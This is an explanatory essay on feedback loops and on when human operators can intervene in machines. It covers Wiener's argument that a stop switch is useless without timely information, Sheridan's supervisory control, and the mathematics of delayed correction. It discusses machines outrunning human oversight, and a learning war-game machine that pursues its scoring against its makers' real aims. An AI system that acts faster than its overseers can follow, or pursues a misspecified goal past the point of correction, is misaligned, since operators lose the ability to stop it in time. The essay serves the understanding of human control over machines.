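# Information feedback and the timing of human intervention in controlling machines

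## The control loop and the operator's place in it

Feedback is information about the result of an action that comes back to whoever or whatever chooses the next action. A machine's operator is the person who can intervene in its operation, whether they are steering it or only watching it. Operators have control only to the extent that they learn what the machine is doing in time to act. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who did much to make feedback a general scientific idea, warned in 1960 that the ability to switch a machine off is little use to someone who cannot tell when to do so until it is too late. This problem is old in gunnery and on the railways, and it has returned with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions they choose themselves.

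### The parts of a loop

A person is filling a tank from a tap, up to a mark on the inside wall. The mark is the goal. The person's eyes are the sensor, and the comparison happens when the person judges how far the water is below the mark. The action is turning the tap. The controlled process is the water running in and the level rising.

In one correction, the person sees the water ten centimetres short of the mark and rising fast, judges that it will soon run over, and turns the tap down. The flow weakens and the level climbs more slowly. The person then looks again and sees a level that is partly the effect of their last adjustment. This second look closes the loop because it lets the person use the result of one adjustment to decide the next.

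If the tank has a lid, the person can still turn the tap but can't see the level, so they have to follow an instruction fixed in advance. If the mark is at 100 centimetres and the water normally rises 10 centimetres a minute, the instruction is to run the tap for ten minutes. This is open-loop control, and it works as long as its assumptions hold. If the mains pressure drops and the water rises only 8 centimetres a minute, the person closes the tap at 80 centimetres without knowing that the level is short. With the lid off, they would see the shortfall and let the water run for another two and a half minutes, without needing to know why the flow was weak. Watching the level would also let them correct for a leak or for a tank that was already half full.

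Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, defined feedback as control of a machine by its "actual performance rather than its expected performance". In his example, a lift sent to a floor may be held up on the way, so the landing door should unlock only when the lift is there. Otherwise a passenger may step into an empty shaft. A closed loop also lets a driver use the same habits in a light car and a heavy truck, because the driver responds to the vehicle's actual swerve, steering left when it swerves right.

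Open-loop control is adequate for a machine that has no changes to respond to, such as a music box. Wiener observed that the figures dancing on a music box follow a preset pattern, and that their past movements have practically no effect on their next ones.

A loop can also be open when the sensor works perfectly. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) gave the example of a frog striking at a fly. The strike is so quick that nerve impulses would hardly have time to travel from the retina through the central nervous system to the muscles before it ended. The frog uses its eyes to aim but, in effect, cannot use them to correct the strike. Much of the difficulty of supervising fast machines arises in the same way. The information is available, and someone may even be looking at it, but the action finishes before anyone can use the information to change it.

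### Negative and positive feedback

The person at the tank uses negative feedback, which means that the correction opposes the departure from the goal. James Watt's steam engine governor does the same. Two balls hang on rods from a shaft that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing out and up, and a linkage closes the steam intake. When it slows, they drop and the linkage opens the intake again. Positive feedback adds to the departure, and the term doesn't imply that the effect is good. For example, a loudspeaker howls when its sound reaches its own microphone, because each pass through the amplifier strengthens the signal that the next pass picks up.

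A line of algebra shows how much hangs on the sign. Let *x* be the distance between the water and the mark, and suppose the person opens the tap in proportion to it. Then

d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*,

where *k* stands for how strongly the tap and the mains respond. Starting from a gap *x*₀, the gap after time *t* is *x*₀e^(−*kt*), which shrinks towards nothing. A drop in mains pressure makes *k* smaller, so the tank fills more slowly, but the water still approaches the mark. Reverse the sign, as a plumber might by fitting a float valve the wrong way round, and the equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = +*kx*. Any departure now grows by the same proportion in each equal stretch of time. A millimetre and a metre then differ only in how long they take to become serious.

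Engineers in the 1940s also used "feedback" more loosely, for any arrangement that returns part of a machine's output energy to its input, as in an amplifier. Rosenblueth and colleagues used the word only for behaviour controlled by the margin of error, the gap between where a thing is and where it is meant to arrive, and most later writing on the control of machines follows them. They also saw that positive and negative feedback are less separate than the algebra suggests, because a late correction may push in the same direction as the error.

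### Gun-aiming and the origins of cybernetics

The general account of feedback came out of a weapons problem. Wiener (1948) recounted in *Cybernetics* that by the start of the Second World War, aircraft flew too fast for the older methods of directing anti-aircraft fire. An aeroplane's speed was an appreciable fraction of the shell's, so the gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. He could not correct the shell's course after it left the barrel, so only what he knew about the target before firing could guide the shot.

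Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to build a device that would predict the plane's path from its past course. They hoped this would work partly because a pilot can't change course instantly. A pilot who turns too sharply loses consciousness or breaks up the aircraft, and moving the control surfaces immediately changes only the plane's acceleration, which takes time to alter its velocity and longer to alter its position. The plane's past course therefore limits where it can go over the next short interval. The work also drew attention to human operators, because a gun-pointer or gun-trainer was an essential part of most fire-control systems of the day. Anyone designing the whole system had to describe that person mathematically, along with the gears and motors.

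Wiener and Bigelow came to think that feedback was central to voluntary movement in general. When someone reaches for a pencil, the nervous system guides the movement using continual feedback on how far the pencil is from being in the hand. The person does not order particular muscles to contract, and mostly could not name them. Wiener and Bigelow reasoned that if this were right, some illness should disrupt the feedback. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether he knew of patients who overshoot when they reach for things and then swing back and forth uncontrollably. Rosenblueth did know of such patients; their condition is called purpose tremor, and doctors often find it with injury to the cerebellum.

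Tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis, shows how losing feedback affects control of the body. Damage to the spinal cord blocks sensations from the joints, the muscles and the soles of the feet. The patient's legs are strong and move on command, but he relies on sight to replace the missing feedback. He watches his legs as he walks and cannot stand blindfolded.

Wiener took the tremor as a significant confirmation of the theory. The evidence is more suggestive than conclusive, since it rests on a likeness between a clinical picture and the behaviour of a badly adjusted machine. In the 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues only suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback involved in purposeful movement. Their larger claim was that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet their own classification includes purposeful behaviour without feedback,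 such as the frog's strike. The two are consistent if the claim means only, as they worded it, that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time", because the frog has to see the fly before it strikes. This requirement is too weak for anyone supervising a machine, who also needs to observe it while it runs.

Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the predictor itself was not a success. Engineers had long used feedback in governors and thermostats, and the novelty, in his account, was to apply one analysis to machines, animals and human intention. Wiener's 1948 book extended that analysis to the flow and processing of information and named the field after the Greek word for a steersman, which is also the root of "governor". *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, a cybernetic paper looking back on these years, attributes the shift to the idea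 of a signal, in which the circuit carried information and energy was immaterial. An operator such as a railway signalman supplies very little of the energy that stops a train, and contributes by knowing which signal to set and when.

### The person as part of the loop

Wiener used a railway signalman as an example of a control loop with a human link. The signalman pulls levers that work distant signals and points. He cannot assume that they have moved, because points can freeze and snow can bend signal arms, so he acts on telltales, indicators in the signal box that show the actual position of each one. Wiener likened this to the naval rule that a subordinate repeats an order back to his superior. The likeness is loose, because a repeated order proves only that somebody heard it. An operator who takes an acknowledgement for a result does not know whether the machine has done what he ordered.

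The signalman steers directly, since the signals change when he changes them. This is one of four places an operator can occupy, and the tank can illustrate the others. Suppose a pump with an automatic controller replaces the tap. The operator may consent to each action, in which case the controller calculates the next addition of water, displays it and waits for the operator to agree. Writers on automation describe this operator as in the loop. An operator on the loop instead watches the pump run and can interrupt it. The screen and buttons could be identical in both arrangements, but when the operator does nothing, the pump waits in the first and keeps running in the second. A slow or distracted operator therefore delays the work in the first and lets a fault continue in the second.

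Consent also has a weakness. The operator judges what the machine proposes to do, and learns the result only if a sensor shows it afterwards.

The operator's remaining place is as a reviewer, who reads the pump's record the next morning. Review also closes a feedback loop, but it affects only later fillings. The reviewer can improve the instructions for those, but it is too late to prevent last night's flood.

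### Supervisory control

In practice a single job often mixes these roles, most systematically in supervisory control, where a person sets goals for a machine that runs its own control loop. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea with William Verplank. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and asked how the operator's control varies with the degree of automation. This was a natural next step for the discipline. According to Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, researchers after 1940 worked first on displays and controls, then on models of the entire closed loop, including the operator, and after that on computers that help the operator make decisions or carry them out.

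A mechanical arm removing a nut from a bolt on the seabed shows how the operator and the computer divide the work. The operator, on a ship, places the gripper on the nut, sets a limit for the pulling force and starts the program. The computer closes the gripper, turns it half a revolution and pulls. If the force sensor reads above the limit, the thread is still holding, so the computer returns the gripper to its starting position and turns again. If the reading stays below the limit, the nut is free. The computer does all this without the operator, whose own loop is wider and slower. The operator chooses a task, starts it, checks whether it worked and then chooses the next.

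Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, drew supervisory control as two nested loops. In the older arrangement, a person acts on the process directly by reading displays and working controls. In supervisory control, a computer sits between them. The inner loop runs from the computer to the process and back, and the outer loop runs from the person to the computer and back. When the machinery is far away or there is a lot of it, two computers share the work, one dealing with the person and the other with the task. Communication between the two computers is then limited by transmission delay, the capacity of the link, or the need for one station to divide its time among many machines. The scheme tolerates these limits because the inner loop, next to the process, handles the corrections that cannot wait.

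The operator still has much to do. Sheridan lists six tasks: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring the execution, discovering when the machine has failed or finished, intervening in an emergency or to reprogram it, and learning from experience. Sheridan's similar list in *Automation* adds diagnosing problems as a separate task, between monitoring and intervening. The addition is sensible, since an operator can notice that something is wrong without knowing what to do about it. Sheridan acknowledges in the same work that even with the functions set out, the proper human role in each context remains hard to understand.

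In his diagrams, Sheridan distinguishes the true state of a process from the measurements of it. Operators have only the measurements, even when working the valve by hand. Under supervisory control, most of these measurements reach the operator through the same computer that the operator is supposed to be checking. The operator infers the rest from a mental model of how the process behaves. If the computer and the mental model share a mistake, the display will look normal to the operator.

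## Wiener's argument that a stop switch is not enough

An operator whose display looks normal has no reason to press the stop switch, even if the switch works. Wiener (1960) developed this difficulty into a general argument about machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which he first gave as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and published in *Science* in May 1960.

Wiener rejected the common belief that the makers of a machine can interfere with it and change its policy whenever they like, which people inferred from the idea that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand everything a machine does, but pointed out that this may take them longer than the machine takes to do it, perhaps generations longer. This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its maker, as long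 as it does the job faster.

### The steps of the argument

Wiener scattered the steps over four pages, among remarks on chess, slavery and nuclear war. In order, they are:

1. Human action is feedback action. People guide what they do by information about how things stand and what their last action achieved.
2. To prevent a disaster, a person therefore needs information that shows when to intervene, as well as the power to intervene.
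3. A machine may act on its incoming data faster than a person can follow.
4. The person may therefore understand what the machine is doing only after it has finished.
5. If the action is also irrevocable, understanding it afterwards cannot prevent or repair the harm, so the purpose that people give the machine must be right before it starts.

The first step was familiar by 1960, since Wiener and his colleagues had described voluntary movement as a feedback process in the 1940s. "To live effectively is to live with adequate information," Wiener had written in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (quoted on the website Brain Pickings, 2018). In a chapter added to *Cybernetics* in 1961, he applied this idea to the stop switch. He had often heard that learning machines bring no new danger because people can turn them off whenever they like. He answered that to turn a machine off effectively, people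 need information about whether "the danger point has come", and that having built the machine does not guarantee that they have it.

Wiener's main evidence that makers can lose track of what they have made was learning machines. A simple program for draughts (checkers) scores every legal move using weighted factors, such as pieces won or lost and freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest score. If the weights never change, an opponent who finds a trick that works can use it every time. A learning program occasionally stops to review past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the games that were won, and plays on with those. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written such a program, and according to Wiener, it could beat him fairly consistently after 10 to 20 hours of operation.

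Samuel had supplied the factors and the rule for adjusting their weights, but he could not tell from these alone why the program would choose one move over another after a night of adjustments. Wiener concluded that this way of programming deprives designers and operators of an effective understanding of many of the stages between a machine's data and its conclusions.

In 1961 Wiener went further and treated the programmer's defeat as a sign that the maker of a machine may not know when to switch it off. The example only partly supports this. A draughts program waits for its opponent, who can see the whole board and take his time. If he still loses, it is because he failed to recognise a dangerous position in full view, not because of the machine's speed. A person may therefore miss the danger point because the machine is too fast or because its policy is too obscure, and Wiener's argument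 does not distinguish the two. They need different remedies, since extra time helps with obscurity only if the person can use it to work out what is happening.

### What each example shows

Wiener explained the need for information by comparing two disabilities. A patient with locomotor ataxia, the unsteadiness caused by tabes dorsalis, has strong legs but cannot feel that he is about to fall. A paralysed patient may know that he is falling but be unable to move. Wiener argued that ataxia can be as great a deprivation as paralysis. A stop switch lets the operator act but does not give him the information he needs to know when to act. The comparison also suggests a remedy that Wiener did not pursue in the paper. The patient with tabes walks by watching his legs, and an operator who has lost one source of information may likewise find another, such as the noise of a pump when its gauge has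 failed.

Wiener illustrates the problem of timing with a car approaching a wall. The driver can see the wall, knows what it is and has good brakes, but the car may hit it before he can react. His information is complete and correct but comes too late to use. Because the car has no intelligence, the example also shows that the problem does not depend on a machine having thoughts of its own.

In the old tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy uses his master's magic to make a broom fetch water and then cannot make it stop. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for *Fortune*, cited the apprentice alongside Frankenstein's monster as a sign of how long people have feared that their own devices might destroy them. Wiener used the tale more narrowly, to consider the time a person may need to find out how to intervene. The boy sees the water rising and knows that he must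 stop the broom, but he does not know the spell. Wiener observed that if the boy had needed to look for it in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

Wiener told the story more fully in 1961. In that version, the desperate boy breaks the broom over his knee, and each half goes on carrying water. Breaking the broom is the nearest thing he has to a stop switch, but using it without knowing how the machine works can be worse than doing nothing.

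The bottle factory is the most instructive of the four examples, and it fits the stated premises least well. Its owner has programmed it for maximum productivity. He goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day more than it can sell. Six months is about 180 days, so the surplus reaches

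10,000 × 180 = 1,800,000 bottles.

If the news had reached him after 30 days, the surplus would have been 300,000 bottles. The off switch works equally well on both dates. On day 180 it prevents the next day's 10,000 bottles but does not remove the 1.8 million already in the warehouse.

This factory's machinery works and does what the owner asked, so inspecting it would reveal no fault. The missing information is about sales, and it lies outside the machine. The factory is also slow enough for a clerk to count the crates as they leave. Wiener's premise about speed therefore needs a broader reading than his wording suggests. A machine is too fast for its operator when it does harm before the relevant information reaches him, whether the delay is half a second or half a year.

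Wiener returned to the example in a U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964). He said automation had made it easy to build a factory that could produce more than its whole market could consume. Raising production is then a mistake, but it will look like success if judged by the factory's output figures.

### Fast, irrevocable, or both

Wiener argued that people must get the purpose right in advance when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene". If the action is fast but reversible, or irrevocable but slow, people have more opportunity to correct it.

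Some fast actions are reversible. Suppose an author tells a computer to replace one name with another throughout a 500-page manuscript. It finishes in a second, before she can interrupt, and she then finds that it has also changed the name of a street and two words that contained the same letters. She restores the saved copy and gives a better instruction. Her purpose did not have to be right beforehand, because she could learn from the result and try again. Once the publisher has printed the book, however, the same mistake is much harder to undo.

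An irrevocable action can also be slow. Suppose workmen spend three months stripping the old plaster from a house, destroying paintings underneath that nobody knew were there. If the owner inspects the work every evening and recognises a trace of paint when he sees one, he can stop the work with most of the walls untouched. If he stays away until the end, he loses all the paintings, even though the work was slow enough for him to stop it in time.

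Wiener gave a larger case in his 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report. Asked whether it was too late to halt the drive towards automation, he said that what people had done was irrevocable, because they could never destroy the possibility of using computers. He compared the knowledge to the fruit that Adam and Eve ate. But people could still decide each time whether to use it. Wiener said that they had restrained advances before, and that a country that makes a new weapon need not use it immediately.

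Many actions are only partly reversible. The factory owner could melt down some of his bottles or sell them cheaply the next year, but the cost of doing so and the date his debts fall due ruin him. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the harm people can undo, what that would take and how long they have than to sort actions into reversible and irreversible ones.

Wiener's example that fully met both conditions was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would someday be used to program the pushing of the button. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, since enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, in which somebody decides what counts as winning. If the scoring differed from what the country actually wanted, Wiener warned, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.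 Nobody could interrupt a launch that took seconds, or correct the scoring and fight the war again, so the rules would have to be right from the start.

### Two controllers at different speeds

Wiener also claimed more broadly that the same sort of trouble arises whenever two controllers act together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. As an example in which the human is faster, he gave science, which he described as a process of control and communication through which people come, over a long time, to understand and control matter. Fifty years of this process, Wiener wrote, are like a day in the life of an individual, so on that scale a scientist with a forty-year career takes part for less than a day.

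A scientist may believe that his work serves human ends he cares about. He must constantly check this belief, but he can do so only in part, because many of the consequences will appear after his death and he has to imagine how history might go. Wiener concluded that people cannot simply assume that the faster they put new powers to use, the better.

The machine operator receives results too quickly to act on them, whereas the scientist can act many times before the results of his earlier work arrive.

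"Whenever" overstates the claim, though. A thermostat switches in an instant and a house takes an hour to warm, yet the two work well enough together. Sheridan's supervisory control even relies on the difference in speed, since it leaves urgent corrections to the computer. Different time scales are dangerous when the slower party has to catch the faster one's mistakes before they do harm, or when the faster party keeps acting without allowing for results that have yet to come in.

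### Samuel's objection

Samuel, whose draughts program had supplied Wiener's best evidence, published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* abridges its central passage, so it conveys his thesis more fully than his reasons for it. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie. He argued that it has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, it puts out nothing that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have were either specified in advance by the programmer or derived from those by rules the programmer also specified.

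This is almost exactly the belief that Wiener had set out to reject, and on one reading it is correct. But a person can write the rules and still know very little about the subsidiary intentions, as a simple arithmetic example shows. The rules are to halve a whole number if it is even, to triple it and add one if it is odd, and to repeat this with each result until reaching 1. Starting from 27, the numbers rise and fall, reaching 9,232 at the 77th step and 1 after 111 steps.

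A programmer who gives a computer this rule has supplied everything that determines its output, but he cannot see the 9,232 by looking at the rule. If each step takes him ten seconds on paper, he will reach that number in about thirteen minutes, while the computer will finish in far less than one second. If some harm followed once the numbers passed 9,000, having written the rule would not help him foresee it in time to stop the computer.

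Samuel and Wiener can both be right, because Samuel's thesis is about where a machine's intentions come from and Wiener's argument is about when people find out what those intentions lead to. The bottle factory has no will and follows its owner's instruction, but the owner still goes bankrupt. Samuel does not discuss timing in the abridged passage.

Samuel had better grounds for objecting to Wiener's imagery. Wiener's 1960 paper contains a murderous genie, a clever Greek slave who dominates his Roman master, and a catastrophe of machine dominance that comes "nearer and nearer". These images suggest a rival with a will of its own, but the argument about information does not depend on one. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) insisted that the subject was "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and that people should in all justice hand some of their perplexing problems over to machines.

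Samuel was still critical of Wiener's 1960 paper two decades later. The mathematician P. R. Masani had sent him one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s for comment, and several drafts of his reply survive. In them, Samuel (1981) praised the early paper as level-headed and complained of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in the 1960 one. In one draft he called Wiener's fears largely unjustified. In others he predicted that recent advances in computer chips would have greatly increased Wiener's obsession, without conceding that Wiener was right.

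Samuel and Wiener nevertheless held similar views on whether machines have a will of their own. In one draft, Samuel quoted with approval Wiener's earlier view that the danger of machines lay in their embodying human stupidities and shortcomings, not in any independent will or purpose. The bottle factory is an example of this danger. Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that if people were not smarter than their machines, the result would be suicide, not assassination. Samuel's objection is a good answer to anyone who blames the machine, but it does not make the factory's owner any better informed.

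### Stopping a machine without understanding it

A more practical objection is that people routinely stop machines they do not understand. Someone who smells smoke from a washing machine unplugs it without knowing which part has overheated.

This counts against one version of Wiener's argument. Early in the 1960 paper he wrote that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance if it is to ward off disaster. But an operator can do without a full explanation if some reliable sign of danger reaches him early enough. His 1961 requirement for information about whether the danger point has come is weaker and easier to defend, and the smell of smoke satisfies it.

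Wiener did see some value in a means of taking over. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book whose preface he signed in August 1963, he imagined the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices. He wrote that he would very much hate to ride in it without a handle for taking control if he found himself heading for a tree. The handle is useful to him because he is watching the road and can recognize a tree.

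Many dangers give no warning sign such as smoke, and the unsold stock at the bottle factory is one of them. The same limit applies to devices that make a machine fail harmlessly without waiting for a person. Wiener gave the example of a pump designed to empty itself rather than explode if it breaks down. He thought this technique was legitimate and useful against a danger that people already understand, but of very little value against one whose nature they have not recognised. The pump's designer knows about pressure, but the factory's owner has not thought of unsold stock as a danger, so he has neither an alarm for it nor a device that would stop the line.

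An operator who stopped the machine whenever he felt uneasy, without any sign of trouble, would lose production with every needless stop. He would also have no particular reason to feel uneasy when something was actually wrong. Stopping can itself do harm, as when a pilot shuts down his engines in flight and risks a crash. To use a switch safely, the operator has to know what state it will leave the machine in, which the apprentice did not know when he broke the broom.

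### Slowing the machine down

If the machine is too fast, its owner could run it more slowly. This works for the car, because a driver at half the speed has twice as long between seeing the wall and reaching it, and his eyes and brakes work as well as before.

Slowing production works less well for the factory. If the surplus falls from 10,000 bottles a day to 1,000, the warehouse holds 180,000 bottles after six months instead of 1.8 million. The owner may survive that, but he still learns about it six months late, because a slower production line doesn't speed up the news from the market. A weekly sales report would help him more, and it wouldn't require slowing production.

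Slowing a machine helps least when its policy is hard to understand. Samuel's program already moved at a pace that suited its opponent, and it won. People also use machines for some tasks, such as aiming a gun at an aircraft, because machines are quick, and a machine that waited for its operator's approval might fire too late. Slowing a machine, or dividing its task into stages with a decision between them, helps when the task can wait and the person can use the time to learn something relevant to the decision.

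### Getting the purpose right in advance

The most serious objection is to Wiener's conclusion that people should be "quite sure" beforehand that they have given the machine the right purpose. He also held that people cannot always foresee what their machines will do. But the faults in a purpose usually show up in its results. Maximum productivity sounded like what the factory owner wanted until he saw where it led. If people cannot foresee the results, it is hard to see how they could be sure of the purpose.

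In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener wrote that people usually get what they want by comparing their progress at intermediate points with what they had expected. In such cases "the feedback goes through us", and people can turn back before it is too late. Their foresight can be tentative and reach only some way ahead, because they can extend it when new difficulties appear. If the feedback runs entirely inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its final goal, the designer has to foresee every step at the outset. Wiener expected the penalties for errors of foresight to grow enormously as automation spread.

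Wiener's conclusion holds as a condition for starting the machine, though not as advice people can always follow. If they cannot be sure of the purpose, and will have neither the time to interrupt the machine nor the means to undo the result, they should not start it. Wiener did not say this explicitly in 1960, but he came close in 1964, when he told U.S. News & World Report that programming war games by artificial criteria of success was "top-level foolishness", since nobody had the experience to be an expert in atomic war.

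People can foresee what a machine will do better in some cases than in others. In noughts and crosses, a designer can work through every possible game, so he can be sure of the machine's policy before the first move. The factory owner can run a trial. If he visited the warehouse after a week's production, he would find 70,000 unsold bottles and realise that his instructions lacked a limit, at a loss he could probably afford. Nobody can run a trial of a nuclear war. Wiener said in the same interview that people needed systems to tell them what would happen if they pushed the button in many different circumstances, and above all when not to push it. Such forecasts would be worth having, but they would rely on the same untested assumptions about nuclear war as the war games.

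For less extreme work, Wiener proposed bringing human judgement in earlier. In machine translation, for example, the machine could offer several versions of each sentence and let an expert choose the one that fits the sense. Criticism would then begin long before the translation was complete, rather than when the expert received a finished text to accept or correct. He wanted the same for medical diagnosis, where a machine might pick out the facts that matter and leave the conclusion to the doctor. He expected that a fixed policy that produced a diagnosis without the doctor would sooner or later cause much ill health and many deaths. With a person at the intermediate stages, nobody has to foresee the whole course of the work. In translation, the expert judges one sentence at a time, which is possible if the sentences arrive no faster than he can read them.

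## What late information does to control

Unlike a sentence on a translator's desk, most machines keep changing while information about them travels to the operator, so the operator responds to a state that has already passed. Correcting an old error at full strength can then create a new one, even when every reading is accurate.

### A late correction in the shower

Someone steps into a shower and finds the water 10 degrees too cold. Water takes 4 seconds to travel from the mixer tap to the shower head. The bather turns the tap at a speed proportional to the error they feel, raising the temperature at the mixer by 5 degrees a second when the water is 10 degrees too cold.

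After 2 seconds the water leaving the mixer is the right temperature. The bather cannot know this, because the water on their skin left the mixer before they touched the tap, so they keep turning the tap up. After 4 seconds the first warmed water reaches them. The water leaving the mixer is now 10 degrees too hot, but the water on their skin is still cold, so they keep turning, though more slowly. At 6 seconds the water feels right and they stop. The water leaving the mixer is then 15 degrees too hot, and all the water in the pipe is too hot.

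Between the second and sixth seconds, every turn of the tap makes things worse, though each is a reasonable response to the water the bather can feel. Rosenblueth and colleagues had noticed this effect of late correction. The bather then turns the tap down, again for too long, and the water at the mixer ends up about 21 degrees too cold. The swings widen until the tap can turn no further.

### How much delay a loop can stand

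Let *x* be the error at the mixer and *T* the delay. The bather's rule is

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* *x*(*t* − *T*),

which is the equation for filling the tank, except that the bather responds to the error as it was *T* seconds ago. Here *k* is 0.5 per second. The delay *T* is the whole time between an event and the moment a response to it takes effect. It makes no difference to the equation whether the sensor is late or the tap is, or whether the operator is waiting for noisy readings to become convincing.

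The product *kT* determines how the loop behaves. It is the amount of correction the bather applies before feeling any of it, divided by the error they feel. In the shower, *kT* is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the bather applies twice the correction needed before feeling any of it.

Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, derives the two critical values of *kT* with elementary mathematics. For the lower one, suppose that the error shrinks steadily, as e^(−*rt*). Putting this into the equation gives *r* = *k*e^(*rT*), or

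*rT* e^(−*rT*) = *kT*.

The left side is largest when *rT* = 1, where it equals 1/e, about 0.37. If *kT* is greater than this, no rate *r* satisfies the equation, and the error cannot shrink without swinging. To find the upper value, suppose the error swings for ever by the same amount, as cos *ωt*. The equation then holds only if *ω* = *k* and *ωT* = π/2, which makes *kT* equal to π/2, about 1.57. One full swing takes four times the delay, so each correction arrives a quarter of a swing late.

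In *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, Haskovec (2020) reports that the loop, starting from a steady error, settles without swinging if *kT* is at most 1/e, swings before settling if *kT* is between 1/e and π/2, and swings ever wider if *kT* is above π/2. For the bather, with *k* at 0.5 per second, these thresholds correspond to delays of 0.74 and 3.14 seconds.

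| Delay in the pipe | *kT* | Temperature at the mixer, starting 10 degrees too cold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 seconds | 0.35 | Rises to the right value without overshooting |
| 2 seconds | 1 | Goes 5 degrees too hot, then 2.4 too cold, and settles |
| 3.14 seconds | 1.57 | Ends up swinging by the same amount every 12.6 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2 | Goes 15 degrees too hot, then 21 too cold, and so on, ever wider |

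Wang notes that the lower limit, 1/e, also appeared in studies of how houseflies and tiger beetles chase their targets.

The form of the delay matters as well as its length. A pipe passes on each temperature change in full after 4 seconds, whereas a slow thermometer starts to respond at once and catches up gradually, so its reading mixes recent temperatures with older ones. Haskovec also treats this spread-out delay. To settle without swinging, the loop needs a shorter average delay than with the pipe, at most 0.25/*k*, or half a second for the bather. But in a loop this simple, a slow thermometer never causes growing swings, however slow it is, because some fresh information always gets through.

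### Processes that run away

If the bather does nothing, the water stays 10 degrees too cold, but some processes tend to return to normal on their own, as an overheated room does on a cold day. According to *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016), adding such a tendency to a stable loop like the bather's never makes it unstable.

Other processes run away. Consider a vat in which a chemical reaction gives off heat and goes faster as it gets warmer. A vat slightly above its proper temperature becomes hotter still. If the excess grows at the rate *a*, and the operator cools the vat in proportion to a reading that is *T* old, then

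d*x*/d*t* = *a* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *T*).

The error grows by a factor of e^(*aT*) before the first correction arrives. For example, an error that doubles every 10 minutes grows eightfold during a half-hour delay.

The operator must now satisfy two demands at once. The correction has to be stronger than the growth, so *k* must exceed *a*. It must also be weak enough not to set off widening swings. To find this upper limit, suppose again that the error swings by a constant amount, and write *θ* for *ωT*. The equation then requires

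tan *θ* = *θ*/(*aT*) and *k* = *a*/cos *θ*.

Between 0 and π/2, tan *θ* is always larger than *θ*, so a solution exists only if *aT* is less than 1. As *aT* approaches 1, *θ* approaches 0 and the upper limit on *k* falls to *a*, which is also the lower limit. When *aT* is greater than 1, proportional correction fails at any strength. The longest tolerable delay is therefore 1/*a*, which is about 1.44 doubling times, or 14.4 minutes for the vat.

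The operator gets into difficulty well before the delay reaches the limit. With a delay of 5 minutes, any correction between 1 and 3.9 times the growth rate will hold the vat. At 10 minutes the range narrows to between 1 and 1.7 times, and at 13 minutes to between 1 and 1.17. An operator who has misjudged the growth rate by a fifth may then lose control.

This limit applies to steering the vat back to its proper temperature. An operator who can end the reaction, say by draining the vat, doesn't have to balance one rate against another, but the excess will still grow by a factor of e^(*aT*) before the draining takes effect.

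### Gentler correction and prediction

The bather can avoid the swings by turning the tap more slowly. With a 4-second pipe, the strongest correction that settles without swinging is *k* = 1/(e*T*), or 0.092 per second, less than a fifth of the original value. The mixer then takes about 14 seconds to come within one degree of the right temperature, compared with 4.6 seconds with no pipe and the original *k*. Wang shows that the fastest decline without swinging under this rule has the rate 1/*T*, which the bather cannot improve by choosing another *k*, so in the long run the error shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, in each delay.

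A gentle controller also corrects poorly for a persistent disturbance. Suppose the boiler is failing and the water cools by half a degree every second. The error levels off at 0.5/*k* degrees, where the correction offsets the cooling. That is 1 degree for a bather with *k* at 0.5 and no pipe, but 5.4 degrees for the gentle one. In a runaway process the operator has even less room to be gentle, because a correction weaker than the growth of the error cannot stop it.

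The bather can instead predict the effect of the turns they have already made. They know how far they have turned the tap in the last 4 seconds, and that they have not yet felt any of the change. One second after starting, they have raised the temperature at the mixer by about 4 degrees. The water they feel is still 10 degrees too cold, but they can treat the error as 6 degrees and turn the tap accordingly. The mixer comes within a degree of the right temperature in 4.6 seconds, as quickly as it would with no pipe, and the bather feels the result 4 seconds later.

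In 1957 the engineer Otto Smith invented a controller that estimates the current state of a process when measurements arrive late. The Smith predictor contains a model of the process and calculates its output twice, once without the delay and once with it. The controller uses the undelayed figure as its estimate of the current state. It compares the delayed figure with the actual measurement and adds any difference to the estimate. If the model is right and nothing disturbs the process, the difference is zero, and the controller can correct as firmly as it could without a delay.

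The result then depends on how accurate the bather's model is. If the tap is twice as strong as the bather believes, the mixer is about 7 degrees too hot by the time the first warmed water arrives, but the swings die away. If it is three times as strong, the swings grow, as they did without prediction. The bather also can't predict that someone will start the washing machine, and learns of it only after the pipe's 4-second delay.

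The standard Smith predictor is unsuitable for runaway processes, because any small difference between the model and the process also grows at the rate *a*. Engineers can instead restart the prediction from each new measurement. Any measurement error then grows at the same rate, so an error of 1 degree becomes 8 degrees over three doubling times.

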